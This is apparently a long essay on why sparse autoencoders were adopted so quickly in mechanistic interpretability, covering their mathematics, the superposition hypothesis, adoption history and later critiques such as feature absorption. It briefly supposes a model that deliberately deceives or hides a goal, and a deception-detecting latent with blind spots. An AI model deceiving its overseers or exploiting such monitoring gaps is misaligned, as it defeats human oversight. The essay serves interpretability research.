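# Why sparse autoencoders were adopted so quickly across interpretability research

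## What sparse autoencoders are and how quickly they spread

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. People can often name what a direction stands for, such as Arabic script, legal terms, or the apostrophe in "let's". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the internals of neural networks to work out how they compute their outputs. In the summer of 2023, only a handful of people in that field were training SAEs on language models, but a year later a large part of the field was doing so.

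Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may have spread quickly for several reasons. They fitted a theory that researchers already held, needed no labelled data, were affordable for beginners, produced results that looked good on a web page, and had the support of well-known laboratories and mentors. Choosing among these explanations requires knowing fairly precisely what an SAE does, and who adopted it and when.

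### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for each token. The obvious way to interpret an activation is to take one neuron, which supplies one number in the list, collect the texts on which that number is high, and look for what they share. This sometimes works, but often the texts share nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and cataloguing them reveals very little about how the network works.

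Superposition is a hypothesis about why this happens. A model may need to track far more properties of its input, called features, than it has neurons. Instead of giving each feature its own neuron, the model could store each one as a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular mix of neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so any further directions must overlap with others. When two directions overlap, activity along one also registers, more weakly, along the other. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is present on a small share of tokens, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. For example, a passage is rarely in Arabic and Korean at once, so a model loses little by storing the two languages along overlapping directions. Consistent with this, Bricken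 and colleagues found a neuron that responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

On this view, researchers need to find the directions that represent features, because individual neurons are the wrong unit. This is hard because it means recovering a long list of feature strengths from a shorter list of neuron values. The problem can be solved only because nearly all the feature strengths are zero.

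### What the network computes

An SAE has one hidden layer, wider than the activation it reads. Write $x$ for the activation. An encoder turns $x$ into a list of strengths $f$, and a decoder uses the strengths to rebuild $x$ as a weighted sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)$$

$$x \approx \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

$W_e$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so that a direction is either switched off or present with some positive strength. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

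$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the real one. The other term is the L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the strengths and so pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reconstruction error. The directions must keep a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

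A latent is a hidden unit together with its strength and direction. Practitioners usually measure an SAE's sparsity by its L0, the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind current language models). They studied one with 4,096 latents most closely.

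Many papers call latents "features". A latent is whatever the training run produced, while a feature is something the model supposedly represents, so using one word for both hides the assumption that they match. Bricken and colleagues, for example, identify one latent with Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the latent is only weakly active, the share falls to 25%. It also fails to fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent fires instead. The label clearly has some basis, but the latent is measurably different from the feature "text in Arabic script".

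Neither L0 nor reconstruction error measures that gap. Bricken and colleagues write that they looked for a single measure of whether an SAE was working and found nothing satisfactory. Instead, they used several checks together. They inspected the latents by eye, checked how often each one fired, monitored the reconstruction error, and tested on artificial data where they knew the right answer.

### An example in two dimensions

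A plane has two dimensions, so it holds two directions at right angles. Three directions in the same plane, $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, each of length 1 and 120° from the others, are a small example of superposition, because there are more directions than dimensions. They satisfy $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 = 0$.

Suppose only the second feature is present, at strength 2, so the activation is $x = 2d_2$. Because the three directions cancel, adding the same amount $t$ of each leaves $x$ unchanged, and every code of the form $(t,\ 2+t,\ t)$ with $t \geq 0$ has zero reconstruction error. Perfect reconstruction is therefore not enough to identify which features produced $x$. The L1 penalty on these codes is $2 + 3t$, which is smallest at $t = 0$, so minimizing it gives the correct code, $(0, 2, 0)$.

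The encoder still has to find this code in a single step. A simple encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction and then applies ReLU. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used nearly this encoder in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, with the same weights in the encoder and decoder, plus a learned offset. In this example, the dot products are $-1$, $2$ and $-1$. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so the encoder returns $(0, 2, 0)$, which is the correct code.

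When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the activation is $d_1 + d_2$ and the sparsest exact code is $(1, 1, 0)$. But the dot products are $0.5$, $0.5$ and $-1$, so the encoder returns $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$. The right latents are active, but at half the correct strength, because the two directions partly cancel. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but break the earlier one, and no choice of weights and offsets gets all the cases right. For the first latent to equal 1 on $d_1$, $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_1 + d_3$, its weights would need a zero dot product with both $d_2$ and $d_3$. Since $d_1 = -(d_2 + d_3)$, their dot product with $d_1$ would also be zero, so the latent would equal 1 on every input.

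With thousands of dimensions, the directions overlap much less than this, but recovery still gets worse as more features are active at once. The method therefore relies on the assumption that few features are active at a time.

The penalty also makes latents activate less strongly than they should. In the example, all the codes were exact and the penalty only determined which was chosen, but real training trades exactness against the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$ and only the second latent in play, the loss is $(2 - f)^2 + f$, which is lowest at $f = 1.5$, although exact reconstruction needs $f = 2$. A reader did this calculation in the comments under the report that started the present wave of SAE work, and said it had changed their mind about the L1 penalty. Much of the technical work of 2024 tried to avoid this shrinkage. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey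 of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), describes the main variants: some separate the decision to switch a latent on from the estimate of its strength, some learn a threshold for each latent, and one keeps only the $k$ strongest latents.

### December 2022 to December 2024

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* on 13 December 2022, when Conjecture was an AI safety company. They made artificial activations from known directions, with twice as many directions as dimensions, and tested whether an SAE would find those directions. To their slight surprise, it did, across an almost tenfold range of penalty settings and with dictionaries up to eight times larger than necessary. The results on a small six-layer language model were unclear. Dictionaries of different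 sizes learned quite different directions, and the plots looked too unlike the artificial case for them to say whether they had found anything real. They also warned that the method might take more compute than training the model under study.

Little was published in the following months. Conjecture posted a small update in April 2023, others replicated the work in June, and a forum post in July tentatively reported about 600 interpretable latents in a small language model. In September, Cunningham and colleagues published a paper on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. Cunningham was affiliated with MATS, a mentoring programme for new AI safety researchers, and with the research group EleutherAI. Bricken and colleagues followed on 4 October with their paper on a one-layer transformer. The two papers were not wholly independent, since Sharkey supervised the Pythia paper, Trenton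 Bricken had commented on Conjecture's report before it was published, and both papers cite that report.

Both papers reported that latents were easier to interpret than neurons. Other researchers responded quickly. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, posted an open-source replication of Anthropic's paper on 23 October. Coding exercises appeared in November and a set of free trained dictionaries in December. On 2 February 2024, Joseph Bloom released SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 Small's residual stream (the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to).

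In 2024 the laboratories scaled the method up. In April Google DeepMind's team published a batch of short results, some of them on GPT-2 XL. In that model, steering with a single latent for anger worked better than an existing technique, but the results for weddings were more mixed. Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May, along with a public demonstration on its model Claude. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* came out in early June, and in July Google DeepMind gave early access to SAEs for its open model Gemma 2. By then people outside the laboratories were training SAEs on many kinds of activations, including those of image models, networks that play chess or Othello, reward models, and the attention layers of GPT-2. A system that used SAEs to write radiology reports appeared in October.

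One forum gives a rough measure of the pace. Much of this work appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site where many interpretability researchers post, and LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* is an index of the posts on the subject. A count of its dated entries, up to the last one on 14 November 2024, gives these figures:

| Period | Posts | Posts per month |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 | 1 |
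| January–August 2023 | 6 | 0.8 |
| September–December 2023 | 13 | 3 |
| January–March 2024 | 18 | 6 |
| April–June 2024 | 24 | 8 |
| July–September 2024 | 39 | 13 |
| 1 October–14 November 2024 | 16 | 11 |

These numbers are a rough measure. Users decide which posts go into the index, and they may have added recent posts more thoroughly than old ones. A few entries have little to do with SAEs, such as one arguing that language models are probably not conscious. The whole field was also growing, and the count does not show what share of interpretability posts were about SAEs. Still, uneven indexing could not produce a rise from less than one post a month to thirteen, and growth sped up in the autumn of 2023, when the two papers came out.

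More formal venues took up SAEs somewhat later. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) presented the Pythia paper, under its original title, at the International Conference on Learning Representations. The organisers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop at ICML (2024), another large machine-learning conference, said they would welcome open-source SAEs as contributions. CCN's *Keynote & Tutorial* (2024) advertises a conference session where neuroscientists could learn to build an SAE, which it describes as "a popular tool". In December, Nanda (2024) gave an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, at the NeurIPS conference, where he set out to assess the evidence for what he called "a big focus" of recent work.

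Nanda was blunter later, telling the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2025 that SAEs had been "a bit of a craze in the field for most of 2024". He had been one of the method's chief promoters and then became one of its best-known critics, so he knew the episode firsthand but also had a change of mind to explain. His dates, at least, agree with the forum's. Another researcher, agarriga, also puts the peak in 2024 in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, and says he stayed out of it. He credits two teams with inventing SAEs in 2023, which leaves out Conjecture's report and everything before it. Dated posts, where they exist, are more reliable evidence of the order of events than these recollections.

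The field's small size also mattered. Anthropic (2024) estimated in April 2024 that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions in the world, 17 of them on its own team, not counting students, part-time researchers and mentees. In a group this size, two or three team leaders and a few dozen newcomers can change what the field works on in months, while a similar change in a large discipline would take a decade.

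Papers continued to describe sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as popular even as doubts about them grew. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (January 2025) is critical of the method but still begins by noting its popularity. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) treats SAEs as one of the field's central techniques and mentions their use in protein models and medical imaging.

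### Trying, pursuing and relying

"Adoption" covers at least three kinds of behaviour, and they call for very different amounts of evidence.

Trying the method means training one SAE on a small model over a weekend, or following a tutorial, to see what it finds. Researchers need hardly any evidence to do that, as long as the idea is plausible and the test takes little time and compute.

Pursuing a method means giving it months of work, or a team, because it might prove good. That decision depends on how valuable the method would be if it worked, whether its faults look fixable, and what else the same people could be doing. Nanda, for example, told 80,000 Hours that he had once thought SAEs might be a "game changer", and that this chance alone had seemed to him to justify a large investment. A researcher can hold that view while thinking success unlikely.

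Relying on a method means using its output as evidence for a further claim, such as that a model reached its answer by a certain route or that it is not hiding a goal. This requires the output to be correct already, however promising the method is.

Lamsiyah and colleagues separate three questions that the literature often conflates when judging whether an interpretation of a latent is right. Suppose a latent is active on text with positive sentiment. It may predict sentiment well, it may let an engineer steer the model's output towards a chosen sentiment, or it may be part of how the model itself judges sentiment. Each of these can be true without the others, so each needs its own test. For example, a latent can remain useful for steering after its supposed role in the model's computation turns out to be wrong. They count a behavioural change without proper controls as weak evidence that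 a latent plays a part in that computation, and the predicted effect of a targeted edit as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also requires checks that the effect did not come from reconstruction error or another path through the network.

The forum count, workshops and tutorials are evidence that researchers tried and pursued sparse autoencoders, but almost no evidence that they relied on them. The steep growth through 2024 is equally compatible with a field that was knowingly making a reasonable bet and with one that had begun to mistake latents for features. Which of these it was depends on what researchers claimed based on their latents and whether those claims held up. The later negative results are relevant to that.

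### What an explanation has to account for

The timing is harder to explain. The theory of superposition was published in 2022, and the recipe for an SAE had been public since that December, along with a demonstration that it worked on artificial data. The need for a method without labels was no greater in October 2023 than it had been in March. Yet only six posts appeared in the first eight months of 2023. These conditions can help explain why SAEs appealed to people once they looked, but they don't explain why so many looked in the autumn of 2023, or why the number kept rising for a year after the two papers. In a review written after both papers were out, Sharkey himself guessed that Conjecture's report had brought this line of work forward by only between 0.1 and 4 months, which implies that he thought others would soon have got there anyway.

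An explanation of why SAEs spread must also account for why other methods did not. Cunningham and colleagues compared SAEs with several alternatives using automated interpretation, in which a language model describes what activates a direction and the score measures how well that description predicts the direction's activity on other text. The alternatives included principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two standard ways of splitting data into directions that, like SAEs, need no labels. Their dictionaries scored lower on average in the early layers of Pythia-70M, but ICA scored as well as the SAE by layer 4, and in the final layer the SAE had almost no advantage. If researchers had chosen methods by interpretability scores alone, there should have been some interest in ICA for later layers, but no comparable wave of ICA work followed.

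The older algorithms for dictionary learning, the family to which SAEs belong, resemble SAEs even more closely. They also look for more directions than dimensions, assume sparsity, and fit the superposition hypothesis just as well. Anthropic's team tried several and chose the SAE because it handled very large datasets, and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features the model itself could not access. Conjecture found that another simple network, an autoencoder trained to remove noise from its input, recovered the artificial directions nearly as well as an SAE, but it was more sensitive to its settings and they dropped it. Nanda recalls a 2021 paper, with Yann LeCun as a senior author, that applied much the same idea to language models and that its laboratory did not follow up.

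If superposition alone explained the enthusiasm for SAEs, the older algorithms should have attracted as much of it, and if the absence of labels alone explained it, so should ICA. Low cost alone doesn't explain it either. Linear probes, which are classifiers trained to detect one chosen concept in an activation, were cheaper than SAEs and far older, but nobody describes a similar surge of interest in them in 2024.

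## Fit with the superposition hypothesis

Superposition theory gave researchers an argument that leads almost directly to the SAE. It has six steps:

1. A network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations.
2. It represents more features than it has neurons.
3. Each feature is present on few tokens.
4. So a long list of directions, with only a few in use on any token, describes the activations well.
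5. Training an SAE recovers that list.
6. People can interpret the directions it recovers.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) argued for the first three steps and pointed out that the fourth turns interpretation into sparse coding, a known mathematical problem. The last two steps are claims about SAEs, so nobody could check them without training one.

### Why a network would pack in extra features

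Elhage and colleagues studied very small networks. Each one takes a list $x$ of $n$ feature strengths, squeezes it into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction assigned to one feature. The researchers invented the inputs, so they knew what the features were and could control how rare each one was.

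The smallest case of superposition is two features sharing one number. A designer could use the number for the first feature and ignore the second, or store $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. When only one feature is present, sharing recovers it exactly, because the ReLU sets the negative reading for the other to zero. When both are present at strength 1, they cancel and both are read as zero. Suppose each feature is present independently with probability $p$, always at strength 1. The average squared error is $p(1-p)$ if the second feature is replaced by the best constant guess, and $2p^2$ if the two features share the number. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one third, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is about fifty times smaller.

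Trained networks followed the same pattern. When five features were usually present, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the ReLU, which never stored more features than it had dimensions. Researchers still use this toy model. For example, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses it to distinguish partial superposition, where directions overlap but some features are still lost, from full superposition, where the network represents every feature.

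It is harder to establish whether large networks also use superposition. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear which of their results would carry over, but they had two indirect reasons to expect superposition in language models. First, many features must be extremely rare, since models know about people as obscure as some of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up less than one token in a million. Second, polysemantic neurons are common, as the theory predicts. However, *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, a forum post, notes that polysemantic neurons only suggest superposition, even though superposition implies them. In its next round of work, Anthropic found a case of polysemantic neurons without superposition.

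### Three strategies, and why Anthropic dropped one

*Toy Models of Superposition* lists three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could build models without it, or they could search an ordinary model, once it is trained, for an overcomplete set of directions (more directions than dimensions). They could also combine the two by changing the model just enough to make the later search easier.

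Elhage and colleagues weighed searching for directions against building a model without superposition, and saw problems with both. In a search, nobody would know how many directions to look for, and the directions would not line up with the network's individual neurons. For a large model, the search would also mean factoring a matrix of millions of neurons by billions of tokens, perhaps into something a thousand times wider, which they called a major engineering challenge. A model without superposition would probably perform worse, but they thought even a poor one would be a valuable research tool because it would show the true features.

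Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tried to eliminate superposition by training models with increasingly sparse activations, to the point where only one neuron fired at a time. This worked, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

They explain the failure with a model that has a single neuron. The input contains one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and each calls for a different next token. The neuron either fires or doesn't. With no information at all, the best prediction is 25% for each token, and the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss for language models, is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. If the neuron fires only on A, the model is certain in that case and has to guess among three tokens otherwise:

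$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$$

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two tokens left to choose between, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. A yes-or-no signal carries the most information when each answer is equally likely, so training favours the neuron that mixes two unrelated features. Sparsity doesn't prevent this, because the same reasoning applies to whichever neuron is firing.

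The result depends on the loss. If training instead penalized the squared error of the predicted probabilities, both designs would score $\tfrac12$, so training would not favour the mixed neuron. Language models train on cross-entropy, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a fully monosemantic language model, one whose neurons each respond to a single feature. An SAE trains on squared error, so they saw no reason for its latents to have this problem.

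The team settled on the SAE after giving up on the models and finding that standard dictionary-learning algorithms overfitted. Theory had narrowed the options to three, and a failed experiment ruled out the one that Elhage and colleagues had thought would make the best research tool. The one-neuron example also weakens the case for superposition, since it provides another explanation for polysemantic neurons.

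### Directions, planes and circles

Several findings support the idea that features are directions. The best known comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". A more general argument is that most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature is a direction. Bricken and colleagues also cite work on a network trained on the board game Othello. One team found features in it that did not seem to be directions, but Nanda later found a different description of the features in which they were.

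The days of the week are a harder case. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues examined a cluster of SAE latents from GPT-2. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that the activations these latents reconstruct for weekday names form a cycle. A point on a circle has two coordinates, so no single direction can represent the day of the week. An SAE can cover the circle with several latents, each active on part of it, but it doesn't record that those latents belong together.

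The circular features that Engels and colleagues found weaken the superposition hypothesis less than their paper's original title suggests, because a circle lies in a plane, and a plane is still a linear object. A later version of the paper makes the narrower claim that not all features are "one-dimensionally linear". The finding does undermine the assumption that each feature gets one direction, which is built into SAEs. The SAE preserved enough information for Engels and colleagues to find the circle, but they had to look at a group of latents to see it.

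### No single list to recover

If an SAE recovers the network's own list of features, SAEs of different sizes should largely agree once they are big enough. But in 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, while a larger SAE had three, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. This is called feature splitting. It need not be a problem if the larger SAE simply describes the same thing in more detail, but then researchers have to decide which level of detail is right.

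Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that do not break down further. They compared eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two trained on the larger model Gemma 2 2B.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure called stitching. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improves, the added latent carries information that was missing. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and now counts it twice. Trying every combination would take too long, so the paper sorts latents by their cosine similarity to those in the smaller SAE, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. For GPT-2, it treats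 a latent as new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

In a 1,536-latent SAE, 657 latents had no close match in a 768-latent SAE. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure". On text where that latent is active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one. So some of the error in smaller SAEs comes from missing features rather than from blurred ones.

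Using a bigger SAE to fix this creates a different problem. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent, so a blue square activates only one, which lowers the sparsity penalty. This SAE has a "blue square" latent but no "blue" latent, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

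Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents, to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE from about four parts. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

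This is good evidence that latents in large SAEs often overlap in meaningful ways, but weaker evidence about which units the network uses. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, leaving much of what distinguishes one latent from another unexplained. A network could also compute with "Einstein" as a unit even though its direction partly overlaps with those for "scientist" and "German". Leask and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and that they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They advise choosing the SAE size that suits the task. Sharkey, Bloom and Nanda, who had all helped to spread SAEs, co-wrote the paper.

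### Latents with holes in them

Even a latent that seems to match a concept perfectly can miss some cases of it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent that is active on every token starting with E except "elephant". The training loss encourages this, as a small calculation shows.

Let $e$ be the network's direction for "starts with E" and $g$ its direction for "elephant", both of length 1 and at right angles. Other E words have the activation $e$, and "elephant" has $e + g$. Researchers would want one latent for each direction. Both would then be active on "elephant", with an L1 penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. But training can instead give the elephant latent the direction $(e+g)/\sqrt{2}$ and switch the "starts with E" latent off on "elephant". The elephant latent alone, at strength $\sqrt{2}$,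 then reconstructs the activation exactly, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. Encoder weights of $e - g$ are enough to do this, because they make the "starts with E" latent equal 1 on other E words and 0 on "elephant".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this feature absorption because the specific latent absorbs part of the general one. They proved that it lowers the loss when one feature occurs only together with another, as "elephant" does with "starts with E". In an experiment, an SAE with four latents perfectly recovered four independent features in a 50-dimensional space. When the researchers changed one feature so that it appeared only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. Four directions fit easily into 50 dimensions, so the test involved no superposition, and the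 SAE failed on an easier problem than the one it was meant to solve.

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear. They trained linear probes to read a token's first letter from Gemma 2 2B's activations and compared them with the best-matching latents in Google DeepMind's SAEs. No SAE performed as well as the probes. In one SAE, a latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1. But the latent was inactive on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell.

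A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it was active about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Switching it off damaged the model's answer about the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. When the researchers first removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. This is convincing evidence that the model was getting the letter from that part of the latent's direction.

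They then counted how often this happened. A token counts as absorbed if the probe identifies its letter, all the main latents for that letter are inactive, and a single other latent that points partly along the probe's direction has by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe gets right. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma 2 2B and some they trained on two other models, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

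The measure probably misses cases, since it ignores tokens where several latents jointly encode the letter or where the main latent is only weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to a later token. Spelling, however, may be close to a worst case, because every token has exactly one first letter, which makes the hierarchy strict. A concept with looser ties to particular words might be affected less. The problem is still serious for anyone who wants to use a latent as a detector. If a latent for deception were inactive on one kind of deception, a researcher who read only the texts that activate it would not notice the gap.

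### Nested dictionaries as a reply

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training so that absorption no longer pays. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size, each made up of the first $m$ latents. Each has to rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it. Apart from a standard auxiliary term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2$$

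where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

Suppose the "starts with E" latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the elephant latent does not. On the word "elephant", the small dictionary's squared error is 2 if its E latent is inactive, because it reconstructs nothing, and 1 if that latent is active at strength 1. Training therefore now penalizes leaving the E latent inactive. General latents tend to end up in the small dictionaries, where they are useful on many tokens, and later latents can specialize without replacing them.

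On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE kept the general latents active when the specific ones were present, while a standard SAE did not. The problem also appeared in a small model trained on children's stories. A standard SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a standard SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than standard ones but slightly worse reconstruction.

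Bussmann and colleagues took this as a sign that simple changes in training might fix faults that had seemed fundamental. That is largely fair for absorption, but a researcher still has to choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, or a rule for drawing them at random, so the method does not produce a canonical list. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the same useful latents are not guaranteed to reappear when training is repeated or the sparsity is changed. *Tree SAE* (2026) proposed another way to learn hierarchies and used Chanin and colleagues' tests to measure absorption and splitting.

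Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in October 2023, but the weekday result came in May 2024, the absorption paper in September 2024 and the paper on canonical units in 2025. Researchers who adopted SAEs in the autumn of 2023 were therefore relying on an argument whose main weaknesses nobody had yet demonstrated.

### Dictionary learning before 2022

Most parts of the argument for sparse autoencoders are old, so if the argument had been enough to cause rapid adoption, that adoption might have started earlier. In the 1990s, the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published work on sparse coding as an account of how the brain's visual system might represent images.

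Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied the idea to word embeddings in 2015, turning existing embeddings into longer, sparser lists of numbers that people found easier to interpret. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) came closer to the later theory by proposing that the embedding of a word with several meanings, such as "tie", is a superposition of separate directions for those meanings. They used sparse coding to recover a set of shared directions, which they called atoms of discourse. Elhage and colleagues call this work the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. In 2021 Zeyu Yun and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied dictionary learning to the activations inside a transformer, describing each one as a sparse sum of "transformer factors". Nanda remarked on the lack of a sequel to this paper.

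The work on word embeddings is only a loose parallel to sparse autoencoders. A standard word embedding is a fixed entry in a table, so decomposing it reveals something about the word but little about how a network computes. Yun's paper is a much closer parallel because it decomposed a transformer's activations into sparse sums of elements from an overcomplete dictionary, yet it did not lead to widespread adoption of the method.

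Between that paper and the end of 2023, AI safety researchers gained a reason to care about a technique that had mostly served to describe representations. Elhage and colleagues argued that a complete list of a model's features would help researchers show that the model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive people. Conjecture had also tested the method on artificial data with known features, and others could repeat that test. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* mentions replications by Trenton Bricken and by Adam Shai, and was published with its own code because Conjecture's was proprietary. Language models had also become good enough to write descriptions of latents, which made it practical to score thousands of them.

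All of this happened within about two years, so the history cannot show which change mattered most. But the theory directly influenced the first SAE work. Bricken and colleagues describe the early reports by other groups as responses to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and Conjecture's report appeared three months after that paper.

### A crisis over polysemantic neurons

Sharkey offers a broader explanation for why the theory mattered so much in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a 2025 post based on a talk at Google DeepMind. He draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, who argued that scientists work within a shared set of ideas and methods until unsolved problems pile up and lead to a crisis, after which the field moves to a new set. Sharkey applies this account on a smaller scale, dividing mechanistic interpretability into "waves".

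In Sharkey's account, the first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021 and showed that neural networks contain structure that people can interpret, usually by studying single neurons. Polysemantic neurons led to its crisis. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces early signs of the problem to a 2013 study of vision models, which found that individual neurons were no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons. Sharkey credits Chris Olah, later one of the leaders of Anthropic's interpretability work, with first stressing in 2018 how much trouble polysemantic neurons caused for the research programme. After several years without much visible progress, *Toy Models of Superposition* proposed an explanation for these neurons, SAEs offered a way to address the problem, and the second wave began.

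The fit with the superposition hypothesis helps explain why Conjecture's report had more effect than Yun's paper, which had very little. A method attracts more attention once people agree on the problem it solves. But it does not explain the lull after Conjecture's report, since nothing important in the theory changed between then and the autumn of 2023, when evidence appeared that the method worked on language models.

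Sharkey calls his account vague, "handwavy" and partly subjective. He treats mechanistic interpretability as a branch of computational neuroscience, whose researchers had long known about neurons that respond to mixtures of things. But he accepts that someone who sees it as a branch of machine learning could reasonably say it has no settled paradigm yet. He also has a stake in the story, because he helped start the second wave, believes it entered its own crisis in 2025, and is developing a possible successor that decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations.

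Readers disagreed with Sharkey on several points. One doubted that the founding ideas belonged to neuroscience in particular, because they date from a time when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped heavily, and researchers in nearly every field switch off parts of a system to see what happens. Another said that the proposed successor looked like the second wave with weights in place of activations. The sharpest objection was that Sharkey had left out the wider literature on explainable AI, where researchers had already run into many of the same failures. The reader who raised it found the trouble with SAE latents unsurprising and was puzzled that nobody in the field had pointed it out sooner.

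## Finding features without labelled concepts

If a model stores its features as directions, researchers still have to find out which features it has. The older approach is to guess one and look for it. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a model registers that a request is harmful. She collects harmful and harmless requests, labels each one, runs the model on them, and trains a classifier on the activations from one layer:

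$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

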